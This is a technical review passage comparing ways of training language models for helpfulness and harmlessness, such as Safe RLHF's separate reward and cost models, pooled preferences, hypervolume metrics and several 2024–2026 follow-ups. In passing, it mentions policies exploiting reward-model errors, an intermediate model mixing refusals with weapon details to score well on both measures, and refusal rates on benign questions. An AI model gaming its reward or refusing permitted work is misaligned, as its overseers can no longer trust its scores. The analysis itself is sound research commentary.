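where $d$ makes the limit stricter. Dai and colleagues set $d$ to 0 in the first round of training and to 3 in the next two, so the average cost then had to be −3 or lower. On the cost model's own scale, a response with a cost of −3 has a 95% chance of being safe.

The update rule for the multiplier $\lambda$ is

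$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C.$$

The algorithm estimates $J_C$ from a moving average of recent costs. In the first round, $\lambda$ started at 1 and the step size $\alpha$ was 0.01. At those values, an average cost 2 points over the limit raises $\lambda$ by about 2% in one update. The percentage change is proportional to $\lambda$, so the same excess would raise a $\lambda$ of 4 by about 8% and a $\lambda$ of 0.1 by only 0.2%. A multiplier close to zero is therefore slow to rise when harmful answers return.

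### Agreement between annotators

Dai and colleagues also asked annotators for a single overall preference on the first round's responses. Annotators agreed with one another 61.7% of the time on overall preference, compared with 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they judged those two separately.

Two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time, so all three agreement rates are fairly low. If every annotator independently gave the majority's answer with the same probability, that probability would be about 74% for the overall question, 81% for helpfulness and 79% for safety. Asking separate questions would then produce noticeably fewer wrong labels, though about a fifth would still be wrong.

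Differences in prompts, responses and annotator training can affect agreement as much as the number of questions does. BeaverTails, whose annotation method Safe RLHF follows, also used separate questions, but its annotators agreed only about as often as Safe RLHF's did on the overall question.

The researchers also agreed more often with the separate labels, approving at least 90% of them in a 10% sample but fewer than 80% of the overall labels. However, they accepted a batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of its sample, so the higher figure partly reflects that rule. The paper does not explain whether they sent the overall labels back for correction or trained on them unchanged. If they left them unchanged, the pooled reward model learned from labels that would have failed the quality check for the separate ones.

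### The policy trained on one overall preference

Dai and colleagues used these overall preferences to train one reward model, then used it to train a policy with ordinary PPO. GPT-4 compared the policy's answers with Alpaca-7B's. The policy was considerably more helpful than Alpaca-7B, but its harmlessness improved much less than that of the Safe RLHF policy. The researchers plot the win rates but do not discuss the exact values.

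This result could arise because annotators weigh helpfulness heavily when they choose an overall winner, or because of the Borda ranking described earlier. The policy is also only one point on the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers never varied its balance, for example by asking annotators to put safety first or by training on a larger share of dangerous prompts. The policy may therefore simply sit at the helpful end of the same frontier.

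Dai and colleagues tried to select policies fairly. A policy can exploit a reward model's errors when trained for a long time, so for every method they evaluated several stages of a run and kept a good one. They chose it using a small human evaluation and a pair of reward and cost models trained on data from all three rounds. This kept the pooled policy from being judged at a bad stopping point, although the model scores used to select it came from the separated design.

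### Seven fixed weights and a safety classifier

Another experiment kept Safe RLHF's separate helpfulness model but replaced the adaptive multiplier with a fixed weight $\nu$ on cost. Weights of 0.01 and 0.5 favored helpfulness too strongly, while weights of 5, 10 and 100 favored harmlessness too strongly. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both helpfulness and harmlessness, but by less than the adaptive multiplier did.

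This sweep tests only the combination rule, and theory predicts that adapting the rule gives no advantage in the ideal case. All the policies in the sweep learned from the same two reward models, so the sweep doesn't show that a pooled reward model is worse.

The fixed-weight sweep could still help separate the effect of pooling from that of the adaptive multiplier. Dai and colleagues plotted a curve through the sweep's results alongside the policy trained on overall preference. If that pooled policy fell below the curve, it would be at a disadvantage even against policies trained without the adaptive multiplier. But they discuss only the pooled policy's distance from Safe RLHF, which combines the effect of the multiplier with the effects of all the other differences between the two methods.

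The other experiment replaced the cost model with the output of a safety classifier, and harmlessness improved much less, probably because a classifier learns whether a response is safe but not which of two unsafe responses is worse. In about 85% of the first round's pairs, both responses had the same safety label, so only the harmlessness ranking distinguished them. Safety labels are useful for setting the limit, but they don't replace harmlessness comparisons.

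### Three rounds of Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues ran the whole procedure three times, producing policies called Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. Each new round used responses from the latest policy. Before the second and third rounds, they also looked for prompts that could provoke harmful answers and added them to the data.

Annotators judged 53.1% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.5% of Beaver-v3's. The table gives Beaver-v3's leads over Alpaca-7B in Elo points and the win rate each lead implies.

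| Judge | Helpfulness lead | Implied win rate | Harmlessness lead | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 245 | 80% | 268 | 82% |
| Human raters | 364 | 89% | 238 | 80% |

The two kinds of judge nearly agree on harmlessness, but the human raters saw a much larger improvement in helpfulness. Dai and colleagues call the evaluations almost consistent, which is true of the direction of the changes but not of the size of the helpfulness improvement.

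The procedure clearly improved a weak starting model on both qualities. But no policy trained on overall preferences went through three rounds, so the gains can't be attributed to separating helpfulness from harmlessness. New prompts and responses would probably have helped a pooled design too. The researchers also reduced the weight of a loss that kept the policy close to its original instruction data, from 8 in the first round to 2 and then 1, which allowed later policies to change more.

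Some answers from intermediate models suggest how a policy can score well on both helpfulness and harmlessness without being safe. Asked about the ideal murder weapon, Beaver-v1 refused, then described suitable weapons, then refused again. The refusals may have lowered the cost score while the details raised the helpfulness score. Dai and colleagues regard such answers as a stage in improving helpfulness and harmlessness together. Beaver-v3 refused the same request and suggested sources of help.

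The instructions to GPT-4 may also have favored Safe RLHF. GPT-4 was instructed to score each quality separately, but the harmlessness instructions list the same 14 categories of harm that annotators used for the safety labels, so GPT-4 applied criteria that the cost model had learned directly. Under the same instructions, a response that meets all the safety criteria should also "try to bring more helpful information", so the harmlessness score isn't entirely separate from helpfulness. Dai and colleagues wrote these instructions for the three-round comparison and probably used them for the overall-preference policy too.

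The evaluation prompts were questions written for the 14 categories, prompts from public datasets, and a tenth of the provocative prompts from each later round. Much of the helpfulness score therefore came from dangerous or sensitive requests. The paper does not give the number of prompts or test how often the policies refused harmless requests.

### The same comparison on three starting models

Ji and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024 with better data and more starting models. The starting models, Alpaca1, Alpaca2 and Alpaca3, are fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, respectively. From each, they trained one policy by PPO on overall preferences and another by Safe RLHF on separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. The percentages are win rates against the starting model, and the gains are in percentage points.

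| Starting model | Helpfulness, overall preference | Helpfulness, separate preferences | Gain | Harmlessness, overall preference | Harmlessness, separate preferences | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 5.9 | 86.1% | 86.5% | 0.4 |
| Alpaca2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 3.1 | 88.6% | 94.0% | 5.4 |
| Alpaca3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 5.3 | 86.8% | 92.5% | 5.7 |

The policies trained on separate preferences scored higher on both qualities in every case, by an average of 4.8 points for helpfulness and 3.8 for harmlessness. This is better evidence than the 2023 plot because the result held for three models and neither quality improved at the expense of the other.

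In the 2023 study, however, the overall-preference policy fell behind mainly on harmlessness, whereas on Alpaca1, which also comes from LLaMA-7B, it was almost level on harmlessness and fell behind on helpfulness. One reason may be that the overall labels in PKU-SafeRLHF were better. Its annotators gave their overall preference alongside the separate judgements, with safety labels and an analysis by GPT-4 to guide them, so they may have paid more attention to safety than the 2023 annotators, who answered only the overall question.

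Ji and colleagues do not name the judge used for these win rates or give the number of prompts. Both details are also missing from the main text of their 2025 conference version, which has the same results. The gains are therefore hard to assess. If each policy answered a separate set of prompts, the 5.4-point gain on Alpaca2 would need at least about 220 prompts per policy to exceed two standard errors, and the 3.1-point gain would need about 1,000. Fewer would probably be enough if both policies answered the same prompts. The listed settings include only one random seed, so the variation between training runs is also unknown.

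The policies were also compared only with their starting models, not with each other, and win rates against a starting model can hide large differences between policies. On Alpaca1, for example, the Safe RLHF policies trained on PKU-SafeRLHF and on BeaverTails beat the starting model on harmlessness 86.5% and 83.7% of the time. When Ji and colleagues compared those two policies directly, the one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF won 88.4% of the time. A direct comparison of the policies trained on overall and separate preferences might therefore have shown a larger gap than the table suggests, even where the gain was only 0.4 points.

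The choice of dataset had a larger measured effect than the choice between overall and separate preferences. Among policies trained on separate preferences, switching from BeaverTails to PKU-SafeRLHF raised win rates by an average of 10.7 points for helpfulness and 16.1 for harmlessness. For all three models, policies trained on overall preferences from PKU-SafeRLHF had higher win rates on both qualities than those trained on separate preferences from BeaverTails. A developer with a limited budget might gain more from better prompts, responses and annotation than from a second reward model.

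### What changed along with separation

In both studies, the two policies started from the same model, and their reward models learned from the same responses. Ji and colleagues also used the same dataset size, 20,000 items, and the same weight on the loss that preserves the original instruction data. The table below lists the remaining differences between the designs.

| | Overall preference | Separate preferences |
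|---|---|---|
| Rankings for each pair | one | two |
| Safety labels in training | none | one for each response |
| Scoring models | one | two |
| Balance between the qualities | set by the annotators' choices | adjusted during training |

The separated design collects more than twice as many judgements as the pooled design from the same responses. Six responses to a prompt form 15 pairs, so the pooled design gets 15 rankings, while the separated design gets 30 rankings and six safety labels, or 2.4 times as many judgements. With three responses, the separated design gets three times as many. Neither study gave the pooled design extra labels to make up for this.

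The 2024 study's description of its cost model is also unclear. The printed loss contains only the safety-label terms, which would make the cost model a classifier of the kind that did poorly in 2023. But Ji and colleagues describe a ranking loss elsewhere, so they probably left the comparison term out of the formula by mistake.

### What later studies add

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) is mainly about robot control, but it includes a small experiment on the Safe RLHF data. The experiment compares policies trained from Llama-3.2-1B, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. The PPO policy had win rates of 72.5% for helpfulness and 60.7% for harmlessness, and the Safe RLHF policy had 79.4% and 76.5%. As in 2023, most of Safe RLHF's advantage was in harmlessness.

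The other scores make it doubtful that separation alone caused this gap. The PPO policy averaged 2.78 on the helpfulness reward model, compared with 4.05 for Safe RLHF. A policy trained only to raise that score should do at least as well on it as one that must also limit its cost. The PPO policy must therefore have been trained on a different reward or optimised less well for this one. A different reward would give the comparison the same confounds as the Peking University studies, while weaker optimisation would mean that the comparison partly measures the quality of the training.

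The paper also finds a weakness in the standard Bradley-Terry cost model. In simulated robot tasks, where the true cost is known, policies trained with this model exceeded the cost limit in all three navigation tasks. In one, the true cost averaged 50.8 against a limit of 40. The paper attributes this to the model underestimating rare but very large costs. The paper's own cost model, which allows for such costs, raised the language policy's harmlessness win rate from 76.5% to 82.1%. Two designs that both use separate models can therefore differ by as much as the designs with overall and separate preferences did in 2024.

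Other successors to Safe RLHF have changed the constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, which replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. These methods may be safer than Safe RLHF, but they change how the two models' scores are combined, so an improvement wouldn't show whether two reward models are better than one.

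### Two questions or two models

The agreement figures are modest evidence for asking annotators two questions, because they come from one annotation team and BeaverTails did no better with separate questions. They were measured on the labels, before any reward model or policy was trained, so adding a second network can't explain them. Ji and colleagues report how often annotators, GPT-4 and researchers agreed, but not whether agreement was higher on the separate questions than on the overall one.

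The policy results provide no comparable evidence for training two reward models. The policies that learned from two reward models were also the only ones that learned from separate labels, so the improvement might have been just as large with a single reward model trained on those cleaner labels.

*SafeDPO* (2025) shows that separate labels don't require separate models. It reorders the preferences using the safety labels, then trains the policy with a slightly modified form of DPO, without a reward model or a cost model. A similar control for Safe RLHF could train a single reward model on preferences that rank every safe response above every unsafe one and order the remaining pairs by helpfulness. If Safe RLHF still performed better than this control, its advantage would more likely come from the second model or the adaptive constraint than from the labels. PKU-SafeRLHF already contains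 the labels needed for this experiment.

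## Studies that trace the whole trade-off curve

The Peking University studies compared single policies from each design. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 instead test a range of settings, and some draw full curves. They provide good evidence about how to combine two scores, but few include anything like a pooled design. Their rankings also depend on how the researchers reduce a curve to a single number.

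### From a weight sweep to a curve

To draw a curve, researchers vary the weight on helpfulness from 0 to 1, for example in steps of 0.1, and give the remainder to harmlessness. They obtain a policy for each weight, score all the policies on the same prompts, discard any policy that another one dominates, and join the remaining points.

Training a separate policy for every weight is the most direct approach, but it takes the most compute. Rewarded Soups takes less compute because it trains only one policy for each objective, then averages their parameters in proportion to the weights. Other methods train a single policy that takes the desired weights as part of its input.

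Evenly spaced weights rarely give evenly spaced points on the curve. In the earlier three-response example, raising $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 1 lowered the average cost by 0.81, but lowering it by another 0.81 required raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 2. A sweep can therefore leave a long gap in one part of the curve and cluster several policies in another.

### Hypervolume

The most common summary of a curve is its hypervolume. With two objectives, this is the area between the curve and a reference point that represents a poor result. For a set $S$ of policies with scores $(x, y)$ and a reference point $(r_x, r_y)$,

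$$\mathrm{HV}(S) = \text{area}\Big(\bigcup_{(x,y) \in S} [r_x, x] \times [r_y, y]\Big).$$

Each policy covers the rectangle between the reference point and its scores, and areas where rectangles overlap count once. Suppose a method produces three policies with helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (1, 4), (3, 3) and (4, 1), and the reference point is (0, 0). Cutting the covered area into vertical strips gives a hypervolume of 4 + 6 + 1 = 11.

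| Helpfulness | Width | Best harmlessness available | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 to 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 11 |

Adding a policy can raise the hypervolume but never lower it. Without the middle policy, the hypervolume would be only 7. A method tested at eleven weights therefore has an advantage over an equally good method tested at five. Noise increases this advantage, because a policy that scores too high by luck raises the hypervolume, while one that scores too low often has no effect.

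### How the reference point and the axes change the ranking

Suppose method M produces those three policies and method N produces only one, at (3.2, 3.2). With a reference point of (0, 0), M covers an area of 11 and N covers 10.24. With a reference point of (1, 1), N covers 4.84 and M only 4, because M's two extreme policies no longer cover any area. Moving the reference point closer to the policies therefore favors good compromises over a wide range of policies.

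Researchers often take the reference point from the results themselves, so adding a bad method to a study can reverse the order of two others. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) uses the lowest score on each axis among all methods, minus a tenth of the range. For M and N, this gives (0.7, 0.7), and N leads by 6.25 to 5.89. If the study also includes a third method whose only policy scores (0, 0), the reference point moves to (−0.4, −0.4), and M leads by 14.36 to 12.96.

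Multiplying every score on one axis by a constant doesn't change the hypervolume ranking if the reference point is multiplied by the same constant, but a non-linear change of scale can. The choice between plotting a cost model's scores and plotting a rate of safe answers can therefore decide which method wins. Suppose that harmlessness scores of 0, 1, 3, 3.2 and 4 correspond to safe answers 2%, 12%, 88%, 92% and 98% of the time. If the researchers plot these percentages and put the reference point at 0 for helpfulness and 2% for harmlessness, N leads by 288 to 278, whereas M led with the original scores.

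Lee and colleagues also report the inner product, which is the average over all weights of $w \cdot J$, where $w$ is the pair of weights and $J$ is the pair of scores that the policy gets when asked for those weights. The inner product is higher when a policy follows the requested weights, but it also depends on the units of the scores. For example, at equal weights, a policy that scores 5 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness beats one that scores 2 and 4, by 3.5 to 3. Halving the helpfulness scores reverses the order, and the second policy wins by 2.5 to 2.25.

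The preference gap is the difference between a method's best and worst weighted scores. A small gap may mean that the method scores well at every weight, or that the policy's behavior doesn't change with the weights. Lee and colleagues therefore interpret the gap alongside the worst score and the curve.

### Training on the weights a policy handles worst

Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, trains one policy whose prompts begin with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". During training, it draws these weights from a distribution that gradually shifts towards the weights for which the policy currently earns the lowest reward. Lee and colleagues avoided a fixed distribution because no single one worked well for every pair of objectives. Of three fixed distributions, the one concentrated near equal weights was the best for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humor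 and helpfulness.

One study trained Llama-2-7B with PPO and tested eleven weights. The table shows harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails prompts, averaged over five random seeds. Bone Soups is a variant of Rewarded Soups. Rewards-in-Context puts target scores in the prompt, and Panacea builds the weights into the network's layers.

| Method | Hypervolume | Inner product | Worst weighted score | GPU hours |
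|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 18.5 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 1.12 | 0.41 | at least 18.8 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 20.1 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 20.4 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 1.32 | 0.76 | 9.0 |

MAESTRO's lead in hypervolume is several times the variation between seeds. Among the lower-ranked methods, Panacea beats Rewards-in-Context on hypervolume but loses to it on the inner product.

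Lee and colleagues also trained a separate policy for each of the eleven weights, which took 102 GPU hours. In their plots, the single MAESTRO policy matches or beats these specialists. It shouldn't beat perfectly trained specialists, because each one maximizes the reward for the exact weight at which it is tested. Either the specialists were not fully optimized or they stayed closer to the starting model, so the curves partly measure how well each method trains.

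To check whether any method had exploited its reward models, Lee and colleagues rescored the same answers with reward models that no method had used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, while Rewards-in-Context did much worse than before.

The study did not include a pooled reward model as a baseline. Every method used the same two GPT-2 reward models, one trained on the helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF and the other on the harmlessness comparisons. The results therefore compare ways of using two separate scores and provide no evidence about pooling. Training a third GPT-2 model on both sets of comparisons would have taken a small fraction of the compute used to train the policies.

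Comparisons of rules for combining rewards also need to check KL divergence. In *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) leave the language model unchanged and have separate reward models compete to influence each word it writes. They prove that the outcome maximizes a weighted sum of the rewards minus two penalties: the usual KL penalty multiplied by the number of objectives, and another for making any option much less likely. With two objectives, their rule therefore penalizes divergence from the original model at least twice as strongly as an ordinary weighted sum at the same KL setting.

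### A sweep without reward models

RACO, the reward-free method that Chen and colleagues tested with GPT-5.1 as a judge, starts from two DPO losses, one for the helpfulness labels and one for the harmlessness labels. Minimizing an ordinary weighted sum of these losses can improve one objective while worsening the other. For example, if the gradients are (1, 0) for helpfulness and (−0.5, 1) for harmlessness, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the weighted gradient is (0.7, 0.2). A small descent step using this gradient improves helpfulness at a rate of 0.70 but worsens harmlessness at a rate of 0.15.

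RACO adds a correction that favors whichever objective would otherwise gain least. Chen and colleagues used a correction strength of 0.4 for Qwen3's instruction-tuned model. At that strength, the gradient becomes (0.57, 0.46), which improves helpfulness at a rate of 0.57 and harmlessness at 0.18. They also cap each objective's share in the correction at its chosen weight, so that an objective the user cares little about doesn't get too much influence.

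The RACO study trained base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B on BeaverTails at helpfulness weights of 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8. Two judge models released with BeaverTails scored the answers, and RACO had the better trade-off on all four models. GPT-5.1 also compared answers from instruction-tuned Qwen3 and preferred RACO's in 51% to 79% of comparisons, depending on the weight and the rival method. These win rates are hard to interpret because GPT-5.1 prioritized harmlessness.

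The weighted-loss baseline is the DPO counterpart of a pooled reward model, although no method in the study used an explicit reward model. DPO treats $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$ as the reward for a response. Minimizing a weighted sum of the two losses fits this single number to both kinds of label, as Bai and colleagues did when they varied the weight on harmlessness in a pooled reward model. If the labels for a pair conflict and helpfulness has a weight of 0.8, the loss for that pair is lowest when the more helpful response's reward is 1.39 higher, which corresponds to an 80% preference for that response. This gap doesn't depend on how harmful the response is.

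RACO fits the same single reward. Chen and colleagues prove that it converges to a critical point of the same weighted loss, so its advantage must come from stopping before convergence or from reaching a better critical point. Tuning may also contribute, because they chose different correction strengths for different models, and the weighted-loss baseline has no such setting. The study can't show whether separation helps, but it shows that researchers can sweep a pooled objective without collecting new labels.

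### Preference vectors against merged rankings

Liang and colleagues compared their separately trained preference vectors with two methods that merge the labels into one ranking. For each quality, they trained one model on the original labels and another on reversed labels, then subtracted the second model's parameters from the first's to get a vector $\phi$. The final policy is

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \eta_{\text{help}}\,\phi_{\text{help}} + \eta_{\text{harm}}\,\phi_{\text{harm}}.$$

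Changing the coefficients takes seconds and requires no further training. Liang and colleagues tested 25 combinations on Llama-3.1-8B, with each coefficient between −1 and 1, and the scores changed smoothly. However, they tested each rival method at only one setting and compared it with their own policy at coefficients of 1. The table shows scores from Safe RLHF's reward and cost models, refusals of benign questions, and training time on eight H100 processors.

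| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Refusals | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 1.81 | 5.57 | 18.9% | 31 |
| Safe RLHF | 1.58 | 5.44 | 21.2% | 19 |
| Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization | 0.74 | −1.59 | 6.5% | 1 |
| DPO, safety first | 0.72 | −0.45 | 6.7% | 1 |
| Preference vectors | 2.00 | 3.25 | 10.1% | 4 |

Neither preference vectors nor Rewarded Soups beats the other on both helpfulness and harmlessness here, but Rewarded Soups might have matched the preference vectors' result with a lower weight on harmlessness.

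The comparison with the safety-first baseline is more relevant to pooling. This baseline ranks two responses by helpfulness if both are safe and by harmlessness otherwise, then trains a single policy on the merged ranking. Preference vectors dominated both this baseline and Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization on all three starting models. This is some evidence for learning helpfulness and harmlessness separately, although none of the baselines was a pooled reward model.

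But the preference-vector policy also combined parameter changes from four training runs, and it probably moved further from the starting model than the safety-first baseline did. When Liang and colleagues left out the models trained on reversed labels, the scores on Llama-3.1-8B fell to 1.45 for helpfulness and 1.27 for harmlessness, and the policy lost more than half of its harmlessness lead over the baseline. The reversed models may contribute useful information as well as distance. Multiplying the safety-first model's parameter change by several coefficients would show how much of its deficit comes from moving less.

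### A fixed penalty and a cost model without comparisons

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, changed both the combination rule and the cost model. Instead of adapting the multiplier, they maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda \max\big(\mathbb{E}[C] - d,\, 0\big),$$

with a KL penalty, a fixed $\lambda$ and a cost limit $d$. Unlike in a weighted sum, the cost has no effect while its average is below the limit.

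In the ideal problem, this rule gives the same policy as a constraint whenever $\lambda$ is at least as large as the constraint's multiplier $\lambda^*$. In the three-response example, $\lambda^*$ was just under 1.2. A weighted sum with $\lambda = 2$ overshot, lowering the average reward to 1.55. With the new penalty and the same $\lambda$, the policy would stop at the limit and keep an average reward of about 2.15. A developer therefore needs only a large enough $\lambda$, which is easier to choose than an exact one.

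In experiments with $\lambda = 30$, however, Pandit and colleagues found that every answer fell in the safe region but many had low helpfulness scores. Noise might explain this. If training estimates the average cost from small batches, some estimates will exceed the limit even when the true average doesn't, and a large penalty then pushes the policy too far toward safety.

Their cost model is a classifier trained on 2,500 responses, each labeled safe or unsafe, with no comparisons between responses. They argue that comparisons can overwhelm safety labels, since five responses have five labels but ten possible pairs. In their example, the comparisons give a safe response a positive cost because another response is safer. However, the calculation fixes the safer response's cost at −0.9. If training can lower that cost too, both costs can stay below zero in the right order.

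Pandit and colleagues then trained policies with each combination of cost model and rule. Human evaluators judged the answers.

| Cost model | Rule | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| Absolute labels | Adaptive multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| Absolute labels | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

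The new rule alone raised the share of safe answers by 6.3 points and the new cost model alone by 11.3, but together they raised it by 29.6. This conflicts with Dai and colleagues' finding that replacing the cost model with a safety classifier weakened the improvement in harmlessness. The evaluation data may explain part of the difference, because the test prompts came from the same curated collection as the new cost model's training data. That data includes many jailbreaks and harmless answers with alarming words. The new cost model also started from Llama 2's chat version, which Meta had already trained for safety.

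On 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF test data, Pandit and colleagues found that the original cost model flagged all 534 unsafe responses but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. Dai and colleagues had reported 95.6% accuracy for their cost model. An upward shift in the cost scale would produce this kind of error, so a different cut-off might correct much of it.

All the baselines used separate judgements of helpfulness and safety, and none used a pooled reward model. The study therefore provides evidence about the cost labels and the combination rule. It tested only a few penalty settings, so it did not trace a full trade-off curve.

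### Agents on a single falling line

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) reports very different results from training models that use tools, where safety means not taking harmful actions. The study uses the ToolEmu benchmark, which has 144 tasks with simulated tools. In one task, the user asks the agent to raise a patient's medication dosage but doesn't specify the new dose. The agent should look for the missing information or ask for it rather than guess.

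Plaut used DPO to train four open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on safety alone, on helpfulness alone, on both at once, or on one and then the other, in each order. Two language models scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3, and the one that supplied the training scores did not grade the resulting policy. Plaut ran each configuration with three random seeds.

Across all configurations, gains in safety came with losses in helpfulness. A straight line fitted to the changes from the starting models accounted for 77% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.77$). Plaut found no clear Pareto improvement. The order of training affected only where models fell on the line. About 84% of the safety gain survived later helpfulness training, whereas later safety training removed nearly all of the helpfulness gain.

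Training on both qualities at once also gave a result on the trade-off line. This resembles a pooled design because it ranks attempts at a task by the average of their safety and helpfulness scores. Neither this single ranking nor training on one quality and then the other gave a better trade-off, so the study does not support separating the two qualities.

A better trade-off may still have been possible, though. GPT-5.1 scored 2.60 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety, while Phi 4, one of the starting models, scored 2.69 and 1.74. The training data included GPT-5.1's attempts, but the selection rule for the combined condition may have removed the comparisons that showed their advantage. Plaut kept only pairs whose average scores differed by at least 2 points. An ideal attempt scores 3 on both qualities, while a total refusal typically averages 1.5 and a successful but unsafe attempt averages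 between 1.5 and 2. Both gaps are below 2, so the rule would usually discard the pairs that teach an agent to prefer the ideal attempt to either alternative.

Plaut notes that the combined condition may have done poorly because it had far fewer training pairs. Requiring a smaller gap would test this. The study used only DPO, and other training methods might also do better.

### A ceiling in the training prompts

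Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, attribute part of the problem to the prompts. They sampled 16, 32 or 64 responses to each training prompt, looking for some that were both safe and helpful. On purely harmful prompts, over 30% of the responses received the lowest helpfulness score, and taking more samples didn't raise the best scores.

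They then trained a version of Llama 3 with DPO on mixed safety and helpfulness data, choosing the training pairs from these samples. They measured harmlessness as the share of safe answers to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and helpfulness as a win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions.

| Training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Safety data only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
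| Helpfulness data only | 30.0% | 68.3% |
| Mixed, 16 samples | 99.5% | 54.4% |
| Mixed, 32 samples | 99.6% | 53.0% |
| Mixed, 64 samples | 99.4% | 54.3% |

Quadrupling the number of samples had almost no effect. Huang and colleagues conclude that a prompt with only one purpose limits what any response can achieve. If someone asks only for bomb-making instructions, a safe answer can't be very helpful.

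The proposed remedy, MORA, rewrites such prompts to add a second request that the model can answer well. It keeps a rewritten prompt only if the model gives both acceptable and unacceptable responses to it, then pairs the best acceptable response with the worst unacceptable one. In a separate experiment with UltraFeedback as the helpfulness data, MORA scored 96.5% for harmlessness and 79.1% for helpfulness. Ordinary DPO on mixed data scored 56.2% and 71.1%. The competing method with the highest average score reached 94.0% and 70.1%.

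The comparison had no pooled reward model, but its mixed-data DPO baseline is pooled in the same sense as the weighted loss in Chen and colleagues' study. MORA beat this baseline without training a second model, so better prompts can improve the trade-off whether or not the design separates helpfulness from harmlessness. But MORA also used newly sampled responses, while the baselines used existing ones, so the gain isn't due to the prompts alone.

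The two axes also use different prompts. No request in AdvBench needs a helpful answer, and AlpacaEval's general instructions rarely call for a refusal, so a policy could in principle refuse AdvBench's requests without losing helpfulness on AlpacaEval. The safety-trained policy probably lost helpfulness there because the training made its answers to ordinary requests worse or made it refuse some of them.

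## Experiments that control for compute, model count and size

Two reward models take more compute to train and run than one, so a fair comparison should let the pooled design use the extra compute elsewhere. How much extra compute there is depends more on the rule that combines the scores than on the second reward model.

### What a second reward model costs

PPO with one reward model uses four networks. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) lists them as the policy, a reference model (a frozen copy of the starting policy, used to measure KL divergence), the reward model, and a value model, or critic, which predicts the reward and so makes the updates more stable. PPO updates only the policy and the value model during the run.

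Adding a cost model brings the total to five models if the developer sums the reward and cost scores. Safe RLHF's adaptive constraint needs six because it also requires a value model for cost, as Li, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *RED*.

Here is a rough estimate for networks of 7 billion parameters. Writing or scoring a response counts as one unit of compute, and a learning step on it counts as three. A fixed network takes 2 bytes of memory per parameter, and a network in training takes 16.

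| | One reward model | Two, summed scores | Two, adaptive constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed networks | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Networks in training | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Compute per response | 10 | 11 | 15 |
| Memory | 252 GB | 266 GB | 378 GB |

A second reward model adds only about 10% to the compute of policy training. Most of the extra compute in Safe RLHF comes from the second value model.

Li and colleagues compared a fixed sum with the adaptive constraint, using the same reward and cost models for both. On LLaMA-7B, the fixed sum gave a higher average reward (1.68 against 1.38), but the constraint gave more safe answers (67% against 50%). On LLaMA3-8B, the constraint gave a higher reward (15.36 against 14.87) but fewer safe answers (52% against 58%). Neither rule did better on both measures for either model, and the constraint needs about a third more compute per response. The comparison covered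 only one setting of each rule.

A weight sweep multiplies these compute requirements. For eleven balances between helpfulness and harmlessness, the separated design needs two reward models and eleven policies. The pooled design needs eleven policies and, if each balance requires a new data mix, eleven reward models. By the estimate above, a pooled sweep with eleven reward models uses more compute than a separated sweep with summed scores if training a reward model takes over 12% of the compute of a policy run. The threshold is about 61% if the separated sweep uses the adaptive constraint instead. *Pragma-VL* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 160 GPU hours for training a reward model and 560 for training a policy, a ratio of 29%, though it didn't use PPO.

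### Equal steps, equal compute and equal distance

Suppose a pooled policy and a policy with the adaptive constraint each train on 30,000 responses. They take the same number of steps, but the pooled run uses 300,000 units of compute and the constrained run uses 450,000. With 450,000 units, the pooled policy could instead train on 45,000 responses or use a reward model six times as large, not counting the compute needed to train that model.

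Neither adjustment controls how far the policies move from their starting model. If the pooled policy reaches a KL divergence of 20 and the separate-model policy reaches 12, the square-root relationship that Bai and colleagues observed predicts a 29% larger reward gain for the pooled policy from distance alone. A researcher could compare the policies when both are at 12, but the pooled policy would then have used fewer steps and less compute. A study must therefore choose which quantity to match, or report the results for each.

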